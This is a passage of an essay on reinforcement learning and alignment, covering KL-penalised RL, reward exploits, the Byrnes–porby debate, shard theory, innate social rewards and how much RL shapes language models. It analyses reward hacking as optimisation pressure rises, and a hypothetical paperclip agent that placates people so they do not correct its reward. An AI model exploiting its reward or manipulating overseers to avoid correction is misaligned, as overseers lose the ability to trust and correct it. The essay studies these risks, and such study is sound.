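RL with a KL penalty shows the same continuity inside a single algorithm. The training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right].$$

The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, prove that the best policy is the reweighted starting model already familiar from RLHF,

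$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log Z + \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\big)$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the starting policy and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is the one with no divergence from $\pi^*$, which is $\pi^*$ itself. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states, so the result also covers agents that act over many steps.

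Imagine a starting model that gives a normal answer with probability 0.9, a useless one with probability 0.099, and an exploit that fools the reward with probability 0.001. The rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the unnormalised weights are

$$0.9\,e^{5} \approx 133.6, \qquad 0.099\,e^{0} = 0.099, \qquad 0.001\,e^{10} \approx 22.0,$$

and the exploit's share is about 14 per cent. With $\beta = 0.05$, the exponents double and its share becomes about 96 per cent. The normal answer and the exploit are equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.074$. The starting model, the reward and the algorithm are the same throughout, and only the pressure on the reward has changed.

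With no penalty, the best policy gives the exploit every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward, because the standard objective penalises putting any probability on any answer but the best. They argue that RLHF succeeds because it keeps the policy near a sensible target distribution, not because it maximises reward, since non-RL methods with such a target also work well.

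The same exploit can come to dominate the output without any RL algorithm. Developers might fine-tune on answers that score above a threshold, or prompt a Decision Transformer with a particular reward. They might leave the model unchanged, sample many answers and use the one that scores best. The table applies each method to the same three answers, assuming the method works exactly as intended.

| Method | Mild setting | Chance of the exploit | Strong setting | Chance of the exploit |
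|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with a KL penalty | $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.3% | $\beta = 0.05$ | 96% |
| SFT on filtered answers | keep rewards of 0.5 or more | 0.1% | keep only a reward of 1 | 100% |
| Prediction given a desired reward | ask for 0.5 | 0% | ask for 1 | 100% |
| Picking the best of several samples | 8 samples | 0.8% | 5,000 samples | 99% |

Pressure can make the exploit more likely than the normal answer only because the exploit has a higher reward. If both had a reward of 1, the normal answer would remain 900 times as likely at every value of $\beta$. porby's account therefore helps to explain when a badly specified reward will do damage, but it doesn't replace the worry about such rewards.

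The KL penalty is also an incomplete measure of optimization pressure. Hubinger and colleagues report that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Other parts of a common algorithm also limit each update. But these limits apply to the distance from the most recent policy, so many small updates can still move the model far from its starting point.

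*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) stresses that RL on a language model doesn't start from nothing, and that with a KL constraint it mainly redistributes probability within what pretraining has already made possible. This makes the search much narrower than the one by the robot on the mountain. But in the example, the starting model could already perform the exploit too, and a network trained on much of the internet can do a little of almost everything.

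### Reinforcement learning in name only

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and questions whether the usual training of reasoning models needs RL theory at all. It examines Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at a problem with their average. Developers normally apply GRPO to language models with two simplifications: an action only adds to the text, and every token gets an equal share of the final reward. The sequence of decisions then amounts to a single choice among an enormous number of complete answers.

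Under these assumptions, the researchers show that GRPO's update closely resembles repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, raising the probability of correct answers and lowering that of incorrect ones. They also compared the two methods on several small models. On grade-school mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 78.2 per cent after GRPO and 76.4 per cent after the supervised version, while an 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.1 and 91.5 per cent. The gap was wider on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, where the smaller model scored 71.4 per cent with GRPO and 65.9 per cent with the supervised version. It scored 53.6 per cent when trained only on correct answers and zero when trained only on incorrect ones.

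Earlier experience was less favourable to filtering. *Agent Q* (2024) says that fine-tuning on filtered attempts tends to do worse than standard RL, particularly in reasoning. Its version of filtering discards the failed attempts, so some of the difference may arise because standard RL also learns from failures.

This equivalence does not show that current RL is as predictable as learning from human examples. The supervised version still samples from the latest model and trains on a checker's verdict, and Samineni and colleagues attribute the value of RL in this setting to that exploration and filtering. An exploit that fooled the checker would become more common in the model's outputs with either method. The simplification also fits mathematics problems better than work with tools, where sending an email or deleting a file changes something outside the text. *RL in Name Only?* criticizes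 one formulation, and its conference abstract adds that RL in a broader sense could still be a great tool for training language models.

The paper also gives an example of an unintended incentive. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token over 100 tokens and 0.001 over 1,000, so training is more lenient towards long wrong answers. Wrong answers on Countdown became much longer during training with GRPO and with the supervised version that included wrong answers, but not when training used only correct ones. The researchers think people have mistaken this effect for models learning to reason at greater length.

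### MuZero

Byrnes challenged porby on whether structure makes RL predictable. porby had said that every impressive use of sparse rewards relied on a lot of structure, and gave MuZero as an example. MuZero can discover superhuman moves, but the rules of the game and the way the program models them guide its search. porby argued that we can therefore be confident that training won't turn it into a general superintelligence with strong preferences about paperclips.

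Byrnes agreed about board games but doubted this would hold for a system that could learn an open-ended model of the world and itself. He added that future techniques might build such models automatically, or break a distant reward into useful intermediate ones, so that a system could solve hard problems without much help from its designers. porby replied that these techniques would also count as guidance. If a strong language model guided a system's exploration, for example, the system might become superhuman in an open-ended setting, but the guidance would still shape what it found.

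Byrnes accepted that a tightly guided search is predictable and that an unguided one doesn't work. But he thought a search could have enough guidance to succeed and enough freedom to find solutions its programmers had never imagined. He, too, used MuZero as an example. People can tell from its source code that its chess strategies will probably win, but not what those strategies will be. He also cited human civilisation, since nobody could have inferred from the brain's design that people would invent nuclear weapons.

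porby didn't dispute this. He agreed that methods like MuZero can explore more than current RLHF and would be more concerning in a general, open-ended environment. Using them safely, he wrote, requires knowing the scope of the optimisation, which is different from knowing the particular strategies. One can fail to predict any of MuZero's moves and still be sure that it is not secretly plotting against its designers.

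That distinction works well for a board game because the rules fix the scope. For an agent that runs a company, the scope includes whatever affects the company, so "strategies that lead to success" excludes very little. By the end, the two mostly agreed about which systems to worry about, and the systems Byrnes warns about most are among those that count as dangerous under porby's criterion. They still differ over how much we can infer from guidance once a system works in the open world. porby offers no way to measure how widely an optimiser can search, and a designer who could estimate this reliably would already have solved much of the problem.

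### Exploration and changing data

The mathematical equivalences cover which policy is best for a given objective, or which update a method makes on a given batch of attempts, but not how the system comes to make those attempts. Suppose an exploit requires two unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of one in 10,000. A run of a million attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of producing it. But if the first action is also useful for legitimate work, training may raise its probability to one half. A million attempts would then produce the full exploit about 50 times, and each occurrence can earn reward. A fixed dataset doesn't change as the system learns. Exploration can also do harm during training, whatever the finished policy is like.

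The starting point can move as well. If developers take the optimum from one round of penalised RL and use it as the starting model for the next, the exponents add up. Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.5$, the mild setting in the table, give

$$\pi_{10}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\,10\,r(y)/0.5} = \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/0.05},$$

which is the strong setting, with the exploit at 96 per cent. Every round looks cautious when compared with the one before it.

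A changing dataset has advantages too. A system that learned only from a teacher's examples can make an early mistake that the teacher never makes, and then face situations that none of the examples covered. If the chance of such a mistake is 1 per cent at each step, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63 per cent. A system that trains on its own attempts can learn to recover from its mistakes, because its training data includes them. Narrow training therefore makes behaviour predictable mainly in situations like the examples.

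How much freedom a search has may matter less than what limits it. Swamy et al. (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why online RL often beats fine-tuning on a fixed set of human preferences, although in theory it adds no information. They find most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A fairly simple reward model can learn to judge from the data, and RL then has to consider only policies that are optimal for such a simple reward model. In this respect it searches a smaller space than fine-tuning on the fixed preferences does. But the reward model defines that space, so if it has a flaw that a policy can exploit, the policies that remain are the ones that exploit it.

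## The case that reinforcement learning is how brains learn and a natural route to general intelligence

Most of the arguments so far treat RL as optional for developers, but some of the people who built the field consider it more basic. In their view, animals learn by reward, human intelligence developed that way, and a machine with the full range of human abilities will probably have to learn that way too. Readers may also be tempted to conclude that a method that produces ordinary people can't be especially dangerous.

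### One objective for every ability

Richard Sutton, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Barto, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. Whether a reward can express a given goal depends on what information it can depend on. For example, suppose someone walks through two rooms, turns left or right in each, and wants to turn the same way both times. A reward that depends only on the current room and the current turn can't express this goal. Left-left must earn more than left-right, so a left turn in the second room must earn more than a right turn. But right-right must earn more than right-left, so the same left turn must also earn less. A reward that also depends on the previous turn can express the goal. Abel and colleagues (2021) study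 cases like this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) suggest that all forms of intelligence serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. A squirrel that wants to stay fed has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the spot. It needs no separate objectives for vision, memory and social skill, because staying fed in a complicated world requires all of them. Their best worked example is Go. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions, whereas AlphaZero learned all of them from a reward that was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

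On this account, the choice of reward hardly matters. An agent that received +1 for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help, and even build a corporation. The researchers also conjecture that a sufficiently powerful system that learns by trial and error and operates in a rich enough environment will in practice become generally intelligent. They give no guarantee about how much experience it would need.

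Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complains that its supporters repeat it instead of offering evidence. Any behaviour maximises some reward, so it is hard to imagine what observation would count against the thesis. Silver and colleagues agree that one can always invent a reward to fit a behaviour, but they make the stronger claim that simple rewards produce abilities the rewards don't specify. That claim could in principle be disproved, but any failure can be blamed on an agent that was not "powerful enough" or an environment that was not "rich enough". Course slides from McGill University describe the paper as a thought experiment, which seems fair. It gives a reason to try a research programme, and success at Go is some evidence that the programme can work in a small, simple environment.

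### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, think AI is close to exhausting what it can learn from human data, and that the next agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from experience in this way in the wider world, over months or years, with goals that may lie far in the future. They also expect such agents to find better ways of thinking than human language. They point out that an agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits.

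The rewards would change too. At present, a person often judges a model's answer without seeing its results, as when an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it. Silver and Sutton would rather reward the agent when someone eats the cake and likes it. They call such rewards grounded, and argue that judging actions in advance limits performance because it stops an agent from discovering anything its judges fail to appreciate. MONA does nearly the opposite, rewarding each action with an overseer's approval instead of its later results. This made the agent safer by stopping it from blocking a camera.

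They don't propose to pick one signal and maximise it forever. A neural network would calculate the reward from the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and would adapt to what the user wanted. In the simplest version, a request to get fitter might produce

$$r_w = w_1 \cdot \text{steps} + w_2 \cdot \text{sleep} - w_3 \cdot \text{resting heart rate}.$$

The agent learns to raise $r_w$, while the user's reports of satisfaction gradually adjust the weights $w$. If the user complains of exhaustion, the weight on steps falls. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback on top and measurable signals underneath, so that a little human data can direct a lot of learning.

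They acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to understand. They also describe three possible benefits. An agent that keeps learning can notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it. People can correct a bad reward by trial and error, for instance by changing a paperclip-making agent's reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. Experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. They add that none of this guarantees perfect alignment.

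The last benefit is weak where no physical experiments are needed. AlphaProof's hundred million proofs required none, and research on learning algorithms also happens mostly on computers.

Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the plan at a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes training without pretraining or human data, which goes further than the 2025 essay. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. Its new head of reinforcement learning, Junhyuk Oh, has worked on using AI to discover RL algorithms,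 and Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that Ineffable will automate some of its own research. If so, it will be working in the area where physical constraints slow progress least.

Sutton has presented a design, called OaK, for an agent that learns its skills and its model of the world entirely from experience. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that power will inevitably pass from people to AI or to AI-augmented people, and that we might regard these successors much as we regard our children. Someone with this view can favour RL without believing that people will stay in control of what it produces.

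### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

The biological case begins with an algorithm. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the future reward to expect from each state. After every step it calculates an error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and moves the old estimate a little towards the new information: $V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$. The error is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The learner doesn't have to wait for the final outcome, because a change in its expectations is already informative.

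Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 1, the learning rate $\alpha$ be 0.5, and every value estimate start at zero. Because nothing predicts the light, the estimate for the moment before it comes on stays near zero.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
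|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many | about 1 | about 0 | about 1 |
| After many, with no juice | about 1 | about −1 | about 0.5 |

Wolfram Schultz had recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys during tasks of this kind. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the signal meant, the burst came at the signal instead, and the juice produced no response. If the juice failed to arrive, firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) pointed out that a temporal-difference error behaves the same way. The match was remarkable because computer scientists had developed temporal-difference learning for other purposes.

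Recordings alone can't show that the signal causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether it does in rats that had already learned that one cue predicted a reward. If a second cue then appears alongside the first, rats normally learn little about it, because the reward doesn't surprise them. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons at the moment of reward, the rats did learn about the second cue, as if the reward had surprised them.

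Dabney and colleagues (2020) extended the account with an idea from AI, which is to learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. Imagine a reward that is either 0 or 10 with equal probability, and a cell that gives weight $\tau$ to good surprises and $1-\tau$ to bad ones. Its estimate settles where the two balance:

$$\tau\,(10 - V) = (1-\tau)\,V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = 10\,\tau.$$

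A cell with $\tau = 0.1$ predicts a reward of 1, and one with $\tau = 0.9$ predicts 9. A reward of 5 is therefore higher than the first cell's prediction and lower than the second's. The researchers found that dopamine neurons in mice vary in this way, and could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses.

Other researchers dispute the standard account. Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations*, propose that animals learn by looking back from an important event to what reliably came before it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth finding. In one test, mice received sugar water at random times, and their dopamine response grew with experience. Temporal-difference learning doesn't predict this growth, because the rewards never become more surprising. Later results from Qian and colleagues (2025) favour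 temporal-difference learning. When mice received extra rewards without warning, their dopamine response to the original cue fell, but it didn't fall when a different cue announced the extra rewards. The backward-looking model failed to predict this difference. A temporal-difference model could explain it, provided that the model represented the gaps between trials in a suitable way. That condition matters because researchers who can choose how a model represents the animal's situation can make it fit a lot of data.

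Coddington and colleagues (2023) think that dopamine sets how fast an animal changes its behaviour and isn't itself the error signal. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found dopamine signals in one part of the mouse brain that track how unexpected an action was, whether or not it was rewarded, and that seem to build habits through repetition. Treating dopamine as a single reward signal is therefore too simple. But the comparison with AI depends little on which theory is right, because in nearly all of them brains change behaviour according to its results, and none of them concerns whether the resulting animal will be kind.

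### Likely and safe

Even if RL is a likely route to general intelligence, it could still be more dangerous than other routes. The first claim is about which abilities learning can produce, while the danger depends on what a system uses those abilities for.

Silver and colleagues come close to making this point when they write that the ability to generate intelligence may often be orthogonal to the goal. The pebble collector, for example, learns to persuade people and run a corporation because those skills bring in pebbles, and nothing in its reward trains it to care about the people it persuades. If such a trivial reward is enough to produce general intelligence, that strengthens Byrnes's case, because a programmer could get a very capable agent without having worked out what goal to give it.

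In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to combining all goals into a single number, partly for safety reasons. If a factory agent's reward adds output and safety together, a plan with 100 units of output and a safety score of −5 beats one with 80 units and a score of 0. Keeping the two scores separate lets a designer require safety before counting output. This helps with known trade-offs, but someone still has to measure safety correctly.

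### Shard theory and human values

The best argument for the safety of RL is based on human development. If human brains learn by reward, then billions of people are RL systems, and most of them care about someone and don't spend their lives trying to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. Pope and Turner developed this argument in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), which applies Turner's view of reward to how people develop.

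They assume that most of a baby's cortex starts out more or less blank and learns to predict what the baby will sense, while reward shapes it as in Turner's pizza example. A baby whose innate circuits reward it for tasting juice becomes more likely to reach for juice when it sees some. Over time this tendency becomes a shard, the theory's term for a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain situations. Once the child understands more of the world, the same shard can favour a plan to walk to the kitchen for juice. Other shards form around parents, friends and games, and an adult's values result from many shards competing and cooperating.

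On this account, people don't care about a friend in order to get reward, just as they don't go out for pizza in order to get it. Someone who cares about a friend would turn down a pill that promised bliss but would make them stop caring, because they already care about the friend when they evaluate the offer.

Turner also argues that the genome can't hardcode care for one's family, because it can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent the family. It has to rely on crude signals such as sugar, warmth and pain. If these signals and experience are enough to produce people who love their children, that supports Turner's advice to choose rewards based on what they reinforce.

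There is some evidence for shards in artificial agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and several colleagues examined a maze agent from the study by Langosco and colleagues. The agent went to the cheese in some situations and to the top right corner in others. Turner and his colleagues found 11 internal channels that tracked the cheese, and they could send the agent elsewhere by editing those channels. These findings fit an agent with several context-dependent influences better than one with a single goal. But a maze agent can't show that the influences in a much more capable system would include any concern for people.

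### Innate social rewards

Byrnes accepts most of these facts but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that brains choose their actions by RL and planning, and that this usually doesn't produce ruthless people. He thinks the reason is the human reward function, which is far stranger than anything in an AI textbook.

In his account, much of the brain learns during life, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits that, among other things, calculate reward. Some of these circuits deal with food and pain, and others are social. In essays from 2025, he describes two social drives he considers especially important. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that someone we like is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that someone we respect would approve of us.

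Both respond to thoughts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft is worth 5 to the thief, with a 10 per cent chance of being caught and a penalty of 20 if that happens. The expected gain is $5 - 2 = 3$, and it rises to 5 if the thief learns never to get caught. Now subtract 6 whenever the thief thinks about what the victim will feel. The theft is then worth −3 with the original risk and −1 with no risk, so better concealment can't make it worthwhile. Rewards that depend only on behaviour and its results can't do this, which is why Byrnes expects agents trained on them to learn stealth.

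This raises Turner's problem about the genome again, because an innate circuit can't interpret a thought about a victim. Byrnes has sketched a solution in which the brain learns to predict its own bodily reactions, such as wincing, from activity in the cortex. When we think of a friend in pain, some of those predictions are briefly active, and simpler signals indicate that the thought concerns another person. A circuit that combined the two could produce reward without having any concept of friendship. He offers this as a hypothesis, and nobody knows the actual circuits well enough to copy them into a program.

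People with psychopathy give his reading some support. They can be intelligent and understand other people's feelings well, but they feel little guilt or concern. A meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) found that about 1.2 per cent of the general adult population met the standard clinical criteria. Many of them presumably grew up in ordinary families, so an ordinary upbringing and a brain that learns by reward don't seem to be enough for compassion. The evidence is inconclusive, because psychopathy also involves differences in fear and impulsiveness, and no one has isolated a missing social reward.

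Pope and Turner agree with Byrnes that innate rewards matter, and Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists. They differ over how special the rewards have to be. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, most of it unrelated to the brain, so whatever makes people kind must have a fairly compact description. Such a description can still be very hard to find, because there are about $10^{301}$ different programs of just 1,000 bits and we have no good way to recognise the right one before running it in a capable mind.

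### Correcting the reward in time

In *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes applied this reasoning to Silver and Sutton's plan. They propose to fix bad rewards by trial and error. Byrnes regards this as the usual way to debug an agent, which he argues works only until the agent can foresee the correction and prevent it.

Suppose the agent in the paperclip example makes 10 paperclips a day and has 100 days left. If people become alarmed after 10 days and change its reward, it will make only 2 a day from then on, or 280 in total. If it spends a tenth of its effort on keeping people calm, it can make 9 a day throughout, or 900 in total. An agent that judges its plans by the number of paperclips they produce will keep people calm. The ability to notice human distress, which Silver and Sutton list as a safety benefit, would help it do so.

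Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that human feedback could also be viewed as the agent's single overall reward, with the other signals only serving it. Such an agent would have no reason to protect paperclips, but it would have a reason to obtain good feedback by any means, like the agent with the "approve" button. A reward that adapts to users is better than a fixed one as long as users can see what the agent is doing and their corrections take effect. Silver and Sutton don't explain how to preserve those conditions once the agent is more capable than its users.

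The criticism is about future systems. In a comment on the essay, Byrnes expects the debugging loop to keep working for models like OpenAI's o3. He reasons that if RL can teach such a model that correct mathematics is good, it can likewise teach it that flagrant lying is bad. He thought o3's dishonesty was a minor fault that companies would correct very soon. In September 2026 Bengio was still asking why AI agents lie and cheat, so either the fault was harder to correct than Byrnes expected or companies put too little effort into correcting it.

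### How far the analogy with people goes

The optimistic and pessimistic readings of the human case both rely on evolution, which isn't much like a training run. Evolution selected genomes, which set up a brain's learning rules and innate rewards, and each brain then learned over a lifetime. Pope argues in *Evolution Is a Bad Analogy for AGI* (2022) that training a network resembles this lifetime learning, so people's use of contraception is little evidence about whether trained networks will abandon their designers' goals. This weakens a standard argument for pessimism, but the difference between evolution and training also weakens the optimistic argument. If evolution spent millions of years adjusting our social rewards, then human kindness isn't the result of ordinary learning from an arbitrary reward, such as one a programmer might write. Byrnes adds that developers can't repeat the process,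 because they can afford only a few very large training runs, while evolution had an enormous number of lifetimes.

Brains also learn a great deal without reward. Geoffrey Hinton noted that a brain has about $10^{14}$ connections and a life lasts about $10^9$ seconds. Determining those connections from experience would take about $10^5$ pieces of information per second, which only the senses could supply. Most of what we know about the world therefore probably comes from prediction, as shard theory already assumes. Byrnes agrees that brains learn their model of the world by predicting, but says they still use reward to decide what to do with it. In his view, even children who copy adults do so because they want to, whereas imitation is built into the way a language model learns during pretraining.

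In a Heidelberg talk reported by Physics World, Silver proposed an AI that learns like a baby exploring its world, rather than from human data. But a baby also has innate human rewards and spends years in the care of people it depends on. An agent that started with neither would resemble a baby only in how it explores. Silver and Sutton also mention dogs, which learn entirely from experience that happens to include people. But dogs descend from animals that people bred for friendliness over thousands of years. Topál and colleagues (2005) raised wolf pups by hand and found that, unlike dog puppies, they showed no particular attachment to their owners at 16 weeks. A 2022 Swedish study found this attachment in older hand-raised wolves, so upbringing may matter more than the earlier result suggested.

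Even a perfect copy of human motivation might not be safe. Most people live among others who are roughly as strong as they are and can punish them. Rulers and conquerors who did not face this restraint have often treated people badly. Many Native American groups were generous to European settlers, but their generosity did little to protect them. People also vary, so those with little conscience are usually surrounded by others who can restrain them. But a company that trains one AI system may run a million copies of it, and if that system lacks compassion, as one person in eighty does, every copy will lack it too.

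## How much reinforcement learning contributes to today's language models

Byrnes exempts today's language models from his case against RL because he thinks most of their abilities come from imitation. If he is right, arguments about RL agents apply only weakly to these models, but apply more strongly as developers use more RL. Others think his view of these models is already out of date. One commenter in an online discussion suggested that the best models are now RL systems that merely started out as text predictors.

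Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. RL's share of the computing power used in training can be thousands of times larger than its share of the information the model receives, and neither figure measures how much RL improves the model or changes its aims.

### Information per unit of computing power

Byrnes argued in July 2026 that pretraining and SFT explain far more of what a finished model can do than RLVR does, though he doesn't deny that RLVR makes models much more useful.

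He relies partly on a calculation by Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable, so Ord estimates that the model gets about 3 bits per token for most of training. In RL with a pass-or-fail check, the model gets at most one bit per attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Attempts at the longest tasks may take a million tokens, which makes the gap about a hundred times wider.

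Reflection's figures for Beam, a recent model, allow a rough check. Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens carried about 71 trillion bits, at 3 bits per token. Its RL run of just over 100 million attempts carried about 100 million bits, if each attempt was graded only as a pass or a fail. That is between one and two bits from RL for every million from pretraining.

Ord warns that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit would raise the limit for RL. Some information is also more useful than other information. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Millidge (2026) argues that RL can greatly improve a language model within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, because the reward concerns only the task. Most of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, has nothing to do with any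 particular task. On this account, RL makes a small change to the model in a very precise direction. It needs a strong base model because it supplies far too little information to teach a language from scratch.

Readers asked Byrnes why companies would use so much computing power on RL if it conveys so little information. One answer was that further pretraining now brings smaller gains, so a small improvement at tasks customers pay for can be worth more than slightly better prediction of everything.

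Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they use for RL. Byrnes first guessed that it might be more than half of the total but couldn't remember his source. He changed the guess to 20 per cent when a reader suggested that figure, which the reader had got by asking an AI model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, gives a better figure in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). It reports that it scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, then used more computing power than pretraining had. This is first-hand evidence, but for a single coding model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on RL scaling thin and argues that RL has probably become considerably more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3, so estimates from those models may already be too low.

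### Readable reasoning and paid examples

Byrnes also infers from the readability of chains of thought that RL has influenced current models much less than imitation has. Rewards for final answers don't keep the reasoning readable as imitation does, he argues, so enough RL should let it drift towards whatever works best, which he imagines as a jumble of word fragments from many languages. The reasoning of current models can be odd, but it is nothing like that.

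This evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers can keep reasoning readable on purpose. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so the company added a reward for using a single language when it trained R1. A KL penalty also keeps the text close to that of the starting model.

Text can also stay readable while the computation behind it changes. One reader noted that a mathematician can have a new idea and still write it down in ordinary words. A model could likewise leave out steps or use words with new meanings. Byrnes replied that this might hide some new abilities but not a complete transformation. He compared a teenager in her first number theory class with the researcher she becomes, whose notes the teenager couldn't have followed. Developers report that newer models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

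The safety researcher Rohin Shah expects reasoning to stay readable for some time because language models get most of their abilities from imitation. He and Byrnes may both be right, but each uses the other's conclusion as a premise, so at least one of the two conclusions needs independent support.

Byrnes's third piece of evidence is that companies still pay for examples, especially reasoning written by experts, although he couldn't separate this spending from spending on RL tasks. Spending may be shifting toward RL. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on RL. But spending on one method doesn't imply that the other matters less. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor got better results from RL after first lowering the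 model's pretraining loss. If each kind of training makes the other more effective, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether RL teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. They tested mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

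The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models they were trained from overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. After RL, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average score with one attempt at each problem rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B. Its average is then 96 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the RL-trained model.

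Yue and colleagues saw the same trade-off within a single training run. The success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the rate with 256 attempts gradually fell. On a hard mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem the RL-trained model could. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 such problems from a grade-school set, and at least one of its arguments was valid for 24 of them. It also assigned a high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions.

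Distillation, by contrast, produced a model that beat its base model however many attempts both had. The distilled model had learned by imitating the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. So in these experiments imitation taught a model new ways to reason, but RL didn't. R1 had itself been trained with a great deal of RL, though, so Byrnes would credit RL for what a model learns by imitating R1's reasoning.

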